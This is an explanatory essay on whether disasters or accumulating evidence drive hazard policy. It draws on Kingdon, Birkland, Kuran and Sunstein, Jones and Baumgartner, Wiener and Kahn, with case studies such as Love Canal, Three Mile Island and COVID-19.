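# Focusing events and accumulating evidence as triggers of hazard policy

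## What is a focusing event, and how does it differ from accumulating evidence?

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event, such as an earthquake, an oil spill or a reactor accident, that draws the attention of officials and the public to a problem at about the same time. Accumulating evidence consists of studies, measurements, risk estimates and minor incidents that build up without a single dramatic event and reach officials more slowly. Political scientists compare the two because governments often seem to act on a hazard only after a disaster, even when the evidence had been available for years. Most of their research concerns natural disasters and industrial accidents, but the question of whether governments act only after a disaster now arises about artificial intelligence too.

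Long before 11 September 2001, the US aviation industry understood that it was a target, and most people in it knew that passenger screening was lax. Security specialists were even familiar with the hijackers' method of rushing the cockpit and attacking the crew. These known weaknesses stayed in place until the attacks, after which Congress soon legislated on both screening and cockpit security, and a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, took over the work. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes this case. It is a conference paper by the political scientist whose definition of a focusing event most disaster research uses.

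### Kingdon's three streams

The term goes back to John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which examines why some issues gain government attention while others wait. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy and came to doubt that policy moves in an orderly line from problem to solution. He described three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, analysts, academics and interest groups develop proposals, sometimes long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, party control, lobbying and the national mood.

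The streams occasionally meet in what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, so that change is possible. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who survey current research on the framework, stress that these windows are often fleeting. Someone has to use the opportunity, and Kingdon called this person or group a policy entrepreneur, who prepares a proposal and waits for, or creates, the chance to get it through.

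Evidence and events both enter through the problem stream, where they compete for a place on the agenda, the set of problems to which officials are giving serious attention at a given time. Kingdon calls much of the evidence "indicators", such as the unemployment rate, crime figures and health statistics. A change in an indicator can open a window without any disaster. But he thought the figures often needed "a little push", which could come from a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine.

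Kingdon wrote that focusing events need to be accompanied by ideas already present in the problem and policy streams, or by other similar events. His transport interviewees mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after an airliner and a small aircraft had collided over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 had crashed in Chicago the following year. People find it harder to dismiss two crashes as a fluke than one. On this account, evidence and events complement each other more than they compete, since evidence supplies the problem and the proposal while the event determines the timing.

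Focusing events and accumulating evidence are also less distinct than their names suggest. A precursor, an earlier and smaller failure that showed the same weakness as a later disaster, is itself an event. It counts as evidence because it draws little public notice and only specialists study it.

### Birkland's conditions

A theory of focusing events that covers a plane crash, a fashionable symbol and a senator's illness is hard to test because they have little in common. Birkland (1997) therefore narrowed the idea to events that happen at a particular time and place, and set conditions that researchers can check. *After Disaster*, the book in which he did this, studies earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

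A focusing event must be sudden, so that nobody in the field can plan around its date as they could for an election or a protest march. It must also be relatively rare; Birkland suspects that events which become frequent may stop focusing attention. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania qualifies, although it did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed no one. The harm, actual or potential, must be concentrated on a definable area or community of interest. An air crash meets this condition, unlike a year of scattered road deaths, even though flying is statistically safer than driving. Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time. This last condition matters most politically, because insiders who would prefer to keep a problem quiet lose the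 head start that a technical report gives them.

An event that meets all these conditions is still only a *potential* focusing event. Nobody can tell on the day how much attention it will hold, and Birkland says his theory works backwards from an event's effects. He looked for effects in the two years after an event, but conceded that some fade much sooner and others take far longer to appear. Calling the event "potential" also avoids a circular argument. If researchers used the term "focusing event" only for disasters that had changed the agenda, the finding that focusing events change agendas would be true by definition. Birkland admits that a related bias remains, because scholars tend to study disaster-prone fields and so may be choosing their cases by the outcome.

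Events that meet the same conditions can have very different effects on policy. The 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, whereas the Three Mile Island accident had less concrete results in nuclear policy, which was already highly polarised.

### Where the definition strains

COVID-19 meets only some of Birkland's 1997 conditions for a focusing event. Commentators and scholars quickly called the pandemic a focusing event, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) checked it against those conditions in *During Disaster*. Birkland is one of the four co-authors, so the article partly revises his own work. The pandemic was rare and plainly harmful, but it was not sudden for American policymakers, who had weeks of notice between the first cases in Wuhan in December 2019 and the first known community spread in the United States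 in late February 2020. It was also global, so the harm had no definable location. Officials knew before the public did, though the evidence on this is mixed. The *New York Times* reported the outbreak on 6 January 2020, a day before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated its incident-management structure. The later gap is more persuasive, since widespread coverage began only in February and March.

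Although COVID-19 failed most of the conditions for a focusing event, it had a large effect on the agenda, as a focusing event is supposed to. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of five emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020, and compared the counts with the number of human cases worldwide. They report that when COVID-19 cases rose by one standard deviation, about 1.7 million, entries in the *Congressional Record* rose by almost 70 per cent. That figure is probably too low, because their model uses a logarithmic scale, on which the coefficient of 0.706 implies roughly a doubling (e^0.706 ≈ 2.03). They urge caution because they had only nine months of pandemic data.

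A smaller result from the same model concerns avian influenza. A rise of one standard deviation, about eight human cases, went with about a third more entries in the *Congressional Record*. Congress was responding to what the cases might lead to, since the strain had infected no more than 120 people in any year.

DeLeo and colleagues conclude that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum. They sort episodes by how fast the indicators accumulate and by how long the effects last.

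| | Effects last weeks to a couple of months | Effects last many months or years |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators build up gradually | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little notice from US policymakers | Avian influenza: preparation ahead of a pandemic that did not come |
| Indicators build up rapidly | SARS in 2003: a spike of attention that soon faded, as after most disasters | COVID-19: lasting attention and several policy windows |

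The scheme has no fixed thresholds, and its creators say that neither speed nor duration is enough to bring about policy change. It is useful for showing that evidence can affect an agenda much as a disaster does if it arrives fast enough. An episode can also move from one cell to another as it unfolds.

A second weakness of the definition is Birkland's original assumption that a disaster makes its causes clear and narrows the range of sensible remedies. He withdraws much of this in the 2019 paper. The attacks of 11 September revived a wide range of older aviation-security proposals, from better bomb detectors to tighter controls on airport staff, rather than confining debate to screening and cockpit doors. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act well before the official commission on the attacks reported in 2004, and the political right had wanted many of the act's provisions for years.

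After the killings at Columbine High School in 1999, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, popular music, lax parents and thin school budgets, and the facts of the shooting did not settle which explanation was right. Congress then enacted harsher penalties and funded school security, which were among the few things within its constitutional and political reach. Birkland adds that a perfectly clear event might hinder reform, because compromise needs some ambiguity and defenders of the status quo may resist more strongly without it.

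A disaster attracts public attention, but people then dispute its cause, so the same event can be used to support different lessons. A study, by contrast, usually specifies a cause, whether or not anyone reads it.

### Attention, adoption, money and implementation

Saying that a disaster "led to action" can mean at least four things, and one may be true in a given case without the others.

Attention is the easiest to measure, through hearings, speeches, bills or newspaper stories. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the disasters and accidents he studied changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field, a result that concerns only attention.

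Adoption means that a government has formally chosen a law, a rule or a new institution. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé's (2026) review for the Brookings Institution, describes later work that splits Kingdon's window in two to separate adoption from agenda setting. In the agenda window, a problem is matched with a proposal. In the decision window, the proposal must survive vetoes and bargaining and win enough party votes, and many proposals go no further.

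Spending is also a policy change, but it should be counted separately because it can leave the original weakness in place. Between March and August 2020 Congress enacted eleven laws on COVID-19, including an $8.3 billion public health measure and a $2 trillion relief package. DeLeo and colleagues find that these laws paid for testing, care and economic relief or relaxed the rules of existing programmes, and that none of them changed institutions to prevent another pandemic. This is an early finding, since they wrote in the middle of the crisis and expected reform later. Even if reform followed, a new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone has learned from it, as they warn.

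After the vote, agencies must implement the policy by hiring staff, writing detailed rules, inspecting and enforcing. Signé notes that there is often a gap between the policy a government adopts and the results it achieves. Even in the quick American response to the 2001 attacks, the Department of Homeland Security was not legally created until late 2002 and did not open until 2003.

### Four hypotheses and four questions

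When a policy follows a disaster, at least four explanations can fit the sequence.

According to the event hypothesis, the disaster caused the policy, and no similar policy would have existed without it. If so, the policy's main ideas should date from after the disaster, and comparable countries that had no such disaster should not have adopted them.

Under the evidence hypothesis, studies and indicators had already persuaded the key decision-makers, and the disaster at most made them act sooner. If so, similar measures should also appear where no disaster occurred, as they did when the prospect of an avian influenza pandemic led American policymakers to revisit their emergency organisation and vaccine liability laws.

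Kingdon's idea of an accompaniment leads to the release hypothesis, in which evidence has already led to a proposal, the proposal has stalled, and the event allows it to pass. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which followed the Exxon Valdez spill, seems to fit this pattern. The hypothesis is also the easiest to confirm on weak evidence, because after almost any disaster a diligent researcher can find somebody who had proposed something similar. A fair test requires a specific proposal that had stalled and then passed in much the same form.

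Under the coincidence hypothesis, the change was already under way for other reasons and the disaster just happened around the same time. For example, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones judged that the civilian nuclear option in the United States was for practical purposes dead by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident, which many people believe ended the growth of American nuclear power.

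The hypotheses can divide a case between them. Evidence may explain what a law contains while the event explains its date, and a budget increase may have a different cause from the rule that Congress passed beside it. Sorting this out takes the same four questions in each case:

1. What did people know before the event, and which people knew it?
2. What did the event add: new information, a wider audience, or a reason to decide now?
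3. What changed within about five years, counting attention, adoption, money and implementation separately?
4. What lasted after attention had moved on?

Five years is a compromise. Birkland's two years suit the study of attention but are short for rule-making and construction, while DeLeo and colleagues note that policy dynamics often take a decade or more to show. Over a longer interval, it is harder to attribute a policy to the original event, because more elections, recessions and further accidents may have contributed to it.

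The first question needs particular care because "they knew enough to act" is a judgement people make after the disaster, when they can already tell the one warning that mattered from those that came to nothing.

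## Why would a shock move institutions that a report did not?

An inspector's report and an accident can reveal the same fault in the same plant, yet the report may sit in a file for years while the accident leads to a new rule within months. Researchers have attributed the difference to how people judge risk, the politics of regulation and how governments ration their attention. The accident may also be better evidence, in which case officials are right to respond to it.

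### Memory and experience

In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. A driver who has just passed an overturned car will think accidents more likely for a while, although the road is as safe as before. People who read a report that puts the chance of a dam failure at 1 in 10,000 a year get no example to recall, but when a dam bursts, millions of people can see the same example on the evening news.

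People with limited time and poor information may do best to judge risks by the incidents that come most readily to mind, as Kuran and Sunstein (1999) point out in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. Common dangers usually leave more memories than uncommon ones. But this shortcut works poorly for hazards so rare that most people have no memory of them, and for hazards that kill people one at a time and never make the news.

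Experience can also mislead people about rare events. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), by Ralph Hertwig, Elke Weber and two colleagues, compared two groups of people choosing between gambles. One group read the odds. The other had to learn them by sampling outcomes on a computer, and typically stopped after about fifteen draws. Those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely. Part of the reason is that small samples often miss rare outcomes altogether. Similarly, an official who oversees a plant with a 1-in-50 yearly chance of a serious accident has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none in twenty years.

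The experiment does not apply neatly to government, however. A risk assessment is a description, and the subjects who read descriptions worried too much about rare outcomes. If officials behaved like them, reports would influence policy more than they should. Perhaps officials discount reports because they have also seen years of operation without an incident and trust that experience more.

Some accidents alarm people far more than their death tolls would suggest. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) attributes this to an accident's "signal value", or what people think it reveals about accidents still to come. A train crash that kills dozens may have little signal value, because people understand railways and expect an occasional crash, but a small mishap at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can have a great deal, because people read it as a sign that nobody has the technology under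 control. In slides for a 2014 conference, *Recalibrating Risk*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener adds that surprise depends on the baseline, and suggests that a safer society may find the same event more scandalous.

Precursors often fail to act as warnings, partly because people treat near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to assess a space mission manager who had taken risky shortcuts. The shortcuts were the same in every version, but people judged the manager about as favourably when the mission escaped failure only by luck as when nothing had gone wrong, and much more favourably than when the mission failed. Near misses can therefore make an organisation bolder. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people become more careful when they hear a near miss described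 as a disaster that almost happened than when they hear it described as one that somebody avoided.

### Voters, producers and cascades

Even officials who judge a risk correctly may lack a political reason to act on it. Suppose a safety rule would save each of 100 million voters a dollar a year and cost each of ten firms $5 million. The rule is worth having, but no voter will write a letter over a dollar, while every firm will pay for a lobbyist. Mancur Olson made this asymmetry famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Voters also have little reason to study the rule, since one vote will not decide whether it is adopted, a problem economists call rational ignorance. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that most people learn about an issue only when learning is free, entertaining or a civic duty.

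After a disaster, people learn about a hazard without having to look for information. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, finds that for three years after the Exxon Valdez spill, the *New York Times* published about 308 more articles a year mentioning oil spills than the volume of oil spilled would predict. During that time, firms lose the advantage of being the only ones paying attention. The effect on legislators is less certain, since Kahn also finds that House members were on average no more willing to vote for the bills that followed five such shocks.

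Kuran and Sunstein think free information is only part of the explanation, because it does not account for millions of people coming to hold the same belief. They attribute this to an availability cascade, in which an alarming claim gains credibility as more people repeat it. Some people repeat it because they know little and assume that others know more (an informational cascade). Others have private doubts but keep quiet or profess alarm because they fear looking callous (a reputational cascade). Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall, so the next listener finds it more plausible. Activists, companies or officials who understand this process can try to start a cascade, and Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs. They resemble Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs but work more on public opinion than on proposals.

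A cascade requires some people's fear to cause fear in others. A public outcry can occur without one. If a million people see a crash and each independently concludes that flying is dangerous, they are using the availability heuristic in the ordinary way.

### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered the waste with earth and sold the site to the local school board for one dollar. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses were then built. In 1976, after several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed, and local newspapers began reporting on burnt children, black sludge and sickening smells. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said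 in early 1978 that these levels did not threaten health.

In June 1978 the newspaper stories alarmed Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, who went door to door with a petition and became president of the homeowners' association. The health department gave residents tables of blood counts without explaining what they meant. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave. The other residents then asked why it was safe for them to stay. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, soon agreed to relocate 239 families at state expense, and President Carter declared a federal emergency.

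Within days some scientists suggested that officials had exaggerated the danger, but by then reassurance carried little weight. Studies presented to Congress in early 1979 reported very high rates of miscarriage and disease. Other researchers discredited them two years later, but anyone who questioned them at the time risked being called an accomplice in a cover-up. In 1980 somebody leaked a study, not yet checked by the EPA's reviewers, that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. A panel that Carey appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this had no visible effect. In May residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

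Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which authorised $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein consider this a poor use of money because tobacco and bad diet killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year and received far less. But they also report that the EPA had been drafting an ambitious waste law before the 1978 headlines. The cascade may therefore explain Superfund's timing and perhaps its size, but the idea of such a law came earlier, as the release hypothesis predicts.

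Love Canal is less clearly a false alarm than Kuran and Sunstein suggested in 1999, when they wrote that nobody had proved that the contamination, "assuming it occurred", ever posed a significant risk. New York's health department later followed up more than 6,000 former residents. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) did not detect a difference in overall death rates for the period 1979 to 1996. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (2009), by the same team, reported 304 cancers among 5,052 people, or 0.95 times the number expected from rates elsewhere in the state. Bladder and kidney cancers occurred at 1.44 and 1.48 times the expected number, but the cases were so few that chance could explain the excess. The team still described Love Canal as one of the most seriously contaminated waste sites in the country.

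The findings on births point more clearly to harm. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents* (Austin et al., 2011) found a statistically significant increase in premature births among children born there before the relocation. It also reports higher levels of two of the chemicals in blood samples from people who had lived nearest the canal. All these studies have weak measures of exposure, and the cancer study leaves out every case diagnosed before 1979. Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, thought the full effect on health was still unknown. In *The Final White Wash at Love Canal*, the campaign group that Gibbs founded accused the health department of deliberately failing to assess the harm.

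So the record of meetings, headlines and silenced doubters suggests that the residents' fear may well have spread by a cascade, but it may still have been partly justified. Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades can do good by forcing attention to a neglected problem. They also say they chose their cases for how well they illustrate the theory, so their article shows how a cascade works but cannot show how often new laws result from cascades.

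### Scarce attention and friction

The explanations so far concern what the public believes. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that government would act in fits and starts even without public panic. Their 2005 paper, *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, observes that Washington has too much information. Agencies, think tanks and interest groups supply it constantly, because an organisation that stays silent leaves its rivals unopposed. Officials have limited attention, so they fix on one or two indicators and neglect the rest. An ideal government would combine all its indicators into a weighted average and adjust each policy a little whenever the average moved.

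At first, nobody acts on signals from the neglected indicators. Conditions keep changing while the policy stays the same, so the gap between the policy and the problem grows. Eventually the gap, or a new signal on top of it, becomes too large to ignore, and officials rush to take account of facts they had possessed for years. Jones and Baumgartner cite the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Policymakers had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared.

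Institutions add to the delay. A new law needs agreement between people who can block it. Opponents may not bother to fight a trivial change, but they can mobilise against a major one, and while the signal is weak the cost of overcoming them can be high in proportion to it. As the signal gets stronger, some of them may join the bandwagon instead and push for even more than it calls for, so the cost of acting can fall just as the demand for action rises. Jones and Baumgartner call this resistance friction, and they model it with a simple rule:

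- Response = β × signal, if this year's signal plus the unanswered part of earlier signals exceeds a threshold C
- Response = λ × β × signal, if it does not

Here β is the strength of the normal response, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of it that gets through while the accumulated signal is below the threshold C. Suppose C is 3, β is 1, λ is 0.2, and a problem produces a signal of 1 every year. In the first year government responds with 0.2, and the unanswered 0.8 carries over. The total reaches 1.8 in the second year and 2.6 in the third, and the response stays at 0.2. In the fourth year the total reaches 3.4, which is over the threshold, and the response jumps to 1. This is five times the previous year's response, although the signal is no stronger.

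The model implies that the size of an accident is a poor guide to its effect on policy. A modest accident that follows many unanswered warnings can bring much more reform than a terrible accident that follows few. A run of good news can also reduce the pressure for reform by cancelling out the accumulated warnings.

The model also predicts how policy changes should be distributed. If government responded in proportion to many independent signals, yearly policy changes should follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. With friction, there should be more tiny and enormous changes than in a normal distribution, and fewer in between. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed and measure it by kurtosis, which is 3 for the normal distribution. Jones and Baumgartner found this pattern, with a tall central peak and long tails, in the yearly percentage changes in US federal budget categories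 from 1947 to 2003. Their simulation, which ran the rule for a million periods, gave a similar shape, though the real budgets had a sharper peak and fatter tails. They attributed the difference to bandwagons and limits on human attention, which the simulation left out.

Other researchers have found the pattern in British, German and Danish budgets, among others. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) report that within each country they studied, kurtosis is higher in the institutions where decisions are harder to reach. This supports the friction explanation better than the shape of the distribution alone, because friction also predicts which institutions should change most abruptly.

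Fat tails can have other causes, however. Jones and Baumgartner had to pool programmes to get enough data, and a mixture of steady and volatile programmes will produce a tall peak and long tails even if each programme's changes are normally distributed. They also assume that no single input dominates. If long calm spells are broken by occasional catastrophes, even a government that responded in exact proportion would change its budgets in occasional large jumps. And since wars, recessions and elections move budgets too, the distribution cannot show how many of the jumps followed a disaster.

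### A shock as strong evidence

A regulator with no biases and no friction might also ignore ten years of calm and then change course after one accident. For example, she may think it 90 per cent likely that a plant's yearly chance of a serious accident is 1 in 1,000, and 10 per cent likely that it is 1 in 50. Using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, she would multiply the probability she gives each rate by the probability of what then happened if that rate were true, and rescale the results to total 100 per cent.

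After ten years without an accident, the weight on the plant being safe is 0.9 × 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.891, and the weight on it being dangerous is 0.1 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.082. The probability that the plant is dangerous has therefore fallen from 10 per cent to 8.4 per cent. If an accident happens in the first year instead, the weights are 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 and 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and the probability that the plant is dangerous rises to 69 per cent.

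| What the regulator has seen | Probability that the plant is the dangerous kind | Her overall estimate of the yearly accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 1 in 345 |
| Ten quiet years | 8.4% | 1 in 385 |
| One accident in a single year | 69% | 1 in 71 |

A year without an accident is weak evidence about whether a plant is safe or dangerous, because both kinds usually go a year without one. An accident is much stronger evidence, because it is twenty times as likely at a dangerous plant. An observer who had put the chance that a plant was dangerous at 10 per cent would need about 156 quiet years after an accident to return to that estimate. A sudden change of mind after a shock therefore does not prove panic.

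The same calculation applies to inspection reports. If an inspector finds a fault that is twenty times as common in dangerous plants as in safe ones, the regulator should also raise her estimate of the probability that the plant is dangerous to 69 per cent. A regulator who acts on the accident but shelves the report is not updating soundly, unless she has reason to doubt the inspector.

The number of plants matters too. If 400 plants of the same kind are running, the lower figure implies an accident somewhere every two and a half years, and the higher figure implies eight a year. A single accident in a year is then strong evidence for the lower figure, although to a public that sees only the accident, it looks the same however many plants are running. The first step in telling overreaction from sound updating is to ask how many such accidents the earlier estimate implied.

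A second test is whether the response varies with the odds. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser 2011) describes an experiment in which people would pay the same to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in water even when the risk varied tenfold. In another, people demanded the same payment to face a 1 per cent chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to face a certain one. Officials who answer to such people may spend as much on a negligible hazard as on a serious one. Ignoring the odds can also produce too little concern, and *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) notes that people treat some real risks as if they did not exist.

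The remedy should also match what the event revealed. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, killing 230 people, rumours of a bomb or a missile spread quickly. A White House commission proposed new measures against terrorism within 45 days of its creation. Kuran and Sunstein put the measures' direct cost to taxpayers at about $400 million a year, and see signs that the responsible officials never believed the rumours. Accident investigators concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour had exploded in one of the aircraft's tanks, so the crash itself was not evidence for the security measures.

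A response based on sound updating should also last until new evidence or a repair changes the estimate. Kahn finds that press coverage of environmental shocks falls back to its usual level within a couple of years. If policy follows the coverage down while the plant stays as it was, the first response had more to do with attention than with evidence. These tests need an estimate of the risk from before the event, and often nobody made one. Even where one exists, motives can be hard to tell apart. According to Wiener's slides, experts may learn from a crisis or may seize it as an opportunity. A law passed afterward can look the same in either case.

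### Hazards that have never happened

All these explanations assume that a shock eventually comes and that people survive to respond to it. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) considers catastrophes so rare and so large that these assumptions may fail. Societies can learn to manage a commons, such as a fishery or a pasture, because they see it decline, but they cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that has never occurred.

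Wiener identifies three sources of neglect. The first, which he calls the unavailability heuristic, is that people tend to treat a risk as zero when they cannot recall an instance of it. The second, mass numbing, is that concern does not grow with the number of victims, so a million deaths may move people less than the death of one named child. The third, underdeterrence, is that the threat of punishment or lawsuits has little effect when a disaster might destroy the culprits and the courts along with everyone else. He concludes that experts worry more than the public about such hazards, the reverse of the usual pattern.

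The friction model leads to the same conclusion. Pressure builds up only if a problem produces signals, and a hazard with no smaller incidents produces none. Bayes' theorem does not solve the regulator's problem either. Suppose she assigns a 10 per cent probability to a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000, and a 90 per cent probability to a chance of 1 in a million. A century without a catastrophe lowers the first probability only to about 9 per cent. A catastrophe would settle the question, but that is what she wants to prevent. Wiener therefore bases the case for acting in advance on the inability to learn from experience rather than on uncertainty in general, which also surrounds ordinary risks.

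Experts' greater worry about unprecedented catastrophes shows public neglect, as Wiener claims, only if the experts are right. The lack of experience that makes public calm unreliable also removes the usual check on expert alarm, because forecasters of such catastrophes, unlike flood forecasters, do not find out every few years how accurate they are. Wiener partly concedes the point, warning that precaution against one remote danger can divert effort from worse ones or create a new catastrophic risk.

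A hazard can also become vivid without a disaster. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated from preliminary rodent tests that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would cause cancer in about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* showed an apple with a skull and crossbones over it, and schools stopped serving apples. The EPA put the risk at 1 in 111,000 and later at 1 in 250,000, but the manufacturer took Alar off the American market within the year. Kuran and Sunstein describe the episode as another cascade. Here a report did move an industry, although it concerned two things that parents already feared, cancer and danger to their children.

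Some unprecedented hazards have smaller versions. A few human cases of bird flu, for example, drew the attention of Congress to the risk of a pandemic. Wiener's argument is therefore strongest for a hazard that has no smaller version, where the first event to alarm the public would also be the catastrophe.

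## Do disasters usually lead to policy change?

Disasters change what legislators talk about far more reliably than they change the law. Researchers comparing many disasters have mostly found no average effect on votes, national plans or climate policy, although a few disasters, such as Love Canal, seem to have had very large effects.

### Who speaks after a disaster

Birkland measured attention through hearings in the US Congress. For *After Disaster* and his 1998 article, he studied testimony about earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Attention usually increased after such an event, but how committees responded depended on who had organised around the hazard beforehand.

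Earthquakes and hurricanes are comparable in that both can wreck a city and nobody is to blame for either. The seismologists and engineers who study earthquakes formed a close professional community, and since 1977 they have had a federal programme to build on. After an earthquake, they could go to Congress with findings about the damage and proposals for research and safer buildings. No similar group pressed for stronger houses or less building on the coast, so witnesses who testified after a hurricane mostly discussed relief.

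Industrial accidents bring in opposing sides. An oil spill gives environmental groups vivid pictures and puts the oil companies on the defensive. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already entrenched by 1979, and both could use the Three Mile Island accident to argue their case. Opponents could cite the partial meltdown of the reactor, and supporters could cite the containment building, which had held. Birkland concluded that the make-up of the expert and interest groups is an important part of the explanation, and that its influence varies with the type of event.

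Hearings are easy to hold, however, and committees soon move on to other subjects. Kahn counted 52 mentions of Three Mile Island in congressional hearings during the 1979–80 Congress and only three during the 1987–88 Congress. The number of *New York Times* articles about the disasters he tracked fell to about zero within three years. Advocates therefore have roughly one or two Congresses to turn a hearing into a law.

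### Fifteen votes after five disasters

In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, Kahn tested whether disasters change how individual members of Congress vote. He used 380 House of Representatives votes from 1973 to 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had picked as important. Fifteen of them came soon after Love Canal, Three Mile Island, the 1984 Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez spill, and concerned the same hazard as that disaster.

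His regression estimates how much the chance of a pro-environment vote changes when a bill concerns a recent disaster. It compares members with themselves, using a separate average for each member and each year, and adjusts for ideology. If a member sides with the League on 60 per cent of ordinary environmental bills in 1989 but on only 50 per cent of that year's oil-spill bills, that counts as a fall of ten points, however green or conservative the member is in general.

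Members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on the disaster bills, the opposite of what we would expect if disasters had shocked them into supporting regulation. They were also 2.1 points more likely to miss the vote, against a usual absence rate of 9.8 per cent. Kahn suspects that some opponents of regulation stayed away to avoid recording an unpopular position while voters were watching.

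Kahn's explanation for the fall is that environmentalists in Congress see an opportunity after a disaster and propose stricter bills than usual, which the average member finds harder to support. In his data, sponsors of disaster bills took the pro-environment side in 72.7 per cent of votes over their careers, compared with 56.9 per cent for sponsors of ordinary bills. When he reran the test on votes up to 1998, the fall was 3.3 points, and it shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.7 points once he accounted for the sponsor's record.

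Whether a bill passes after a disaster can depend heavily on what it demands. On 29 November 1979, eight months after the Three Mile Island accident, the US House voted 217 to 161 to make the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, report which reactors met its safety rules. The same day, it rejected a six-month moratorium on new construction permits by 254 to 135.

Bill selection probably accounts for much of the fall, but a sponsor's voting record is only a rough guide to how strict a bill is, and the difference between the two groups of sponsors is barely statistically significant. Even after the adjustment, Kahn found no increase in support.

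His sample may also miss the votes on which disasters had the most effect. The League usually leaves out measures that nearly everyone supports, so the sample tends to omit a vote if a disaster has turned a disputed idea into one that few members will oppose. After Three Mile Island, the House voted 350 to 10 to add $5 million for training the NRC's inspectors, and that vote is not in the data. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the House passed an oil-spill liability bill by 375 to 5, following a day of mostly close votes on related proposals.

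The test also doesn't show whether disasters produce more laws. Kahn found that hearings on a hazard jumped in the year of a disaster, and some of the fifteen bills might never have reached the floor without a disaster. Average support per bill can fall even as more bills pass.

### Love Canal, Chernobyl and corporate money

The average of 5.4 points also hides large differences between the disasters. Members were 15.1 points more likely to take the pro-environment side on Love Canal bills than on other environmental bills in the same year, and 27 points less likely on Chernobyl bills. Support was also lower on the Exxon Valdez bills, although the pro-environment side won three of those four votes. On Bhopal bills, Democrats were 6.5 points more likely than usual to support regulation and Republicans were 16.1 points less likely.

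These differences are hard to explain with only five disasters and fifteen bills. The estimates look precise because the full data set has room for more than 165,000 individual votes, but 400 votes on one Chernobyl bill are evidence about only one such bill. Some unrelated feature of that bill could account for much of the 27 points.

Campaign money partly explains which members responded. A member who took no corporate contributions was 5.7 percentage points more likely to vote pro-environment on disaster bills than on others. This difference fell by 7.5 points for every ten percentage points of a member's funds that came from corporations, so it disappears at a corporate share of about 8 per cent. Kahn had contribution data for only 53 per cent of members. Companies may also give to politicians who already agree with them. Kahn's method controls for a member's general leaning, but it cannot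 rule out that some members side with industry mainly when the stakes are high.

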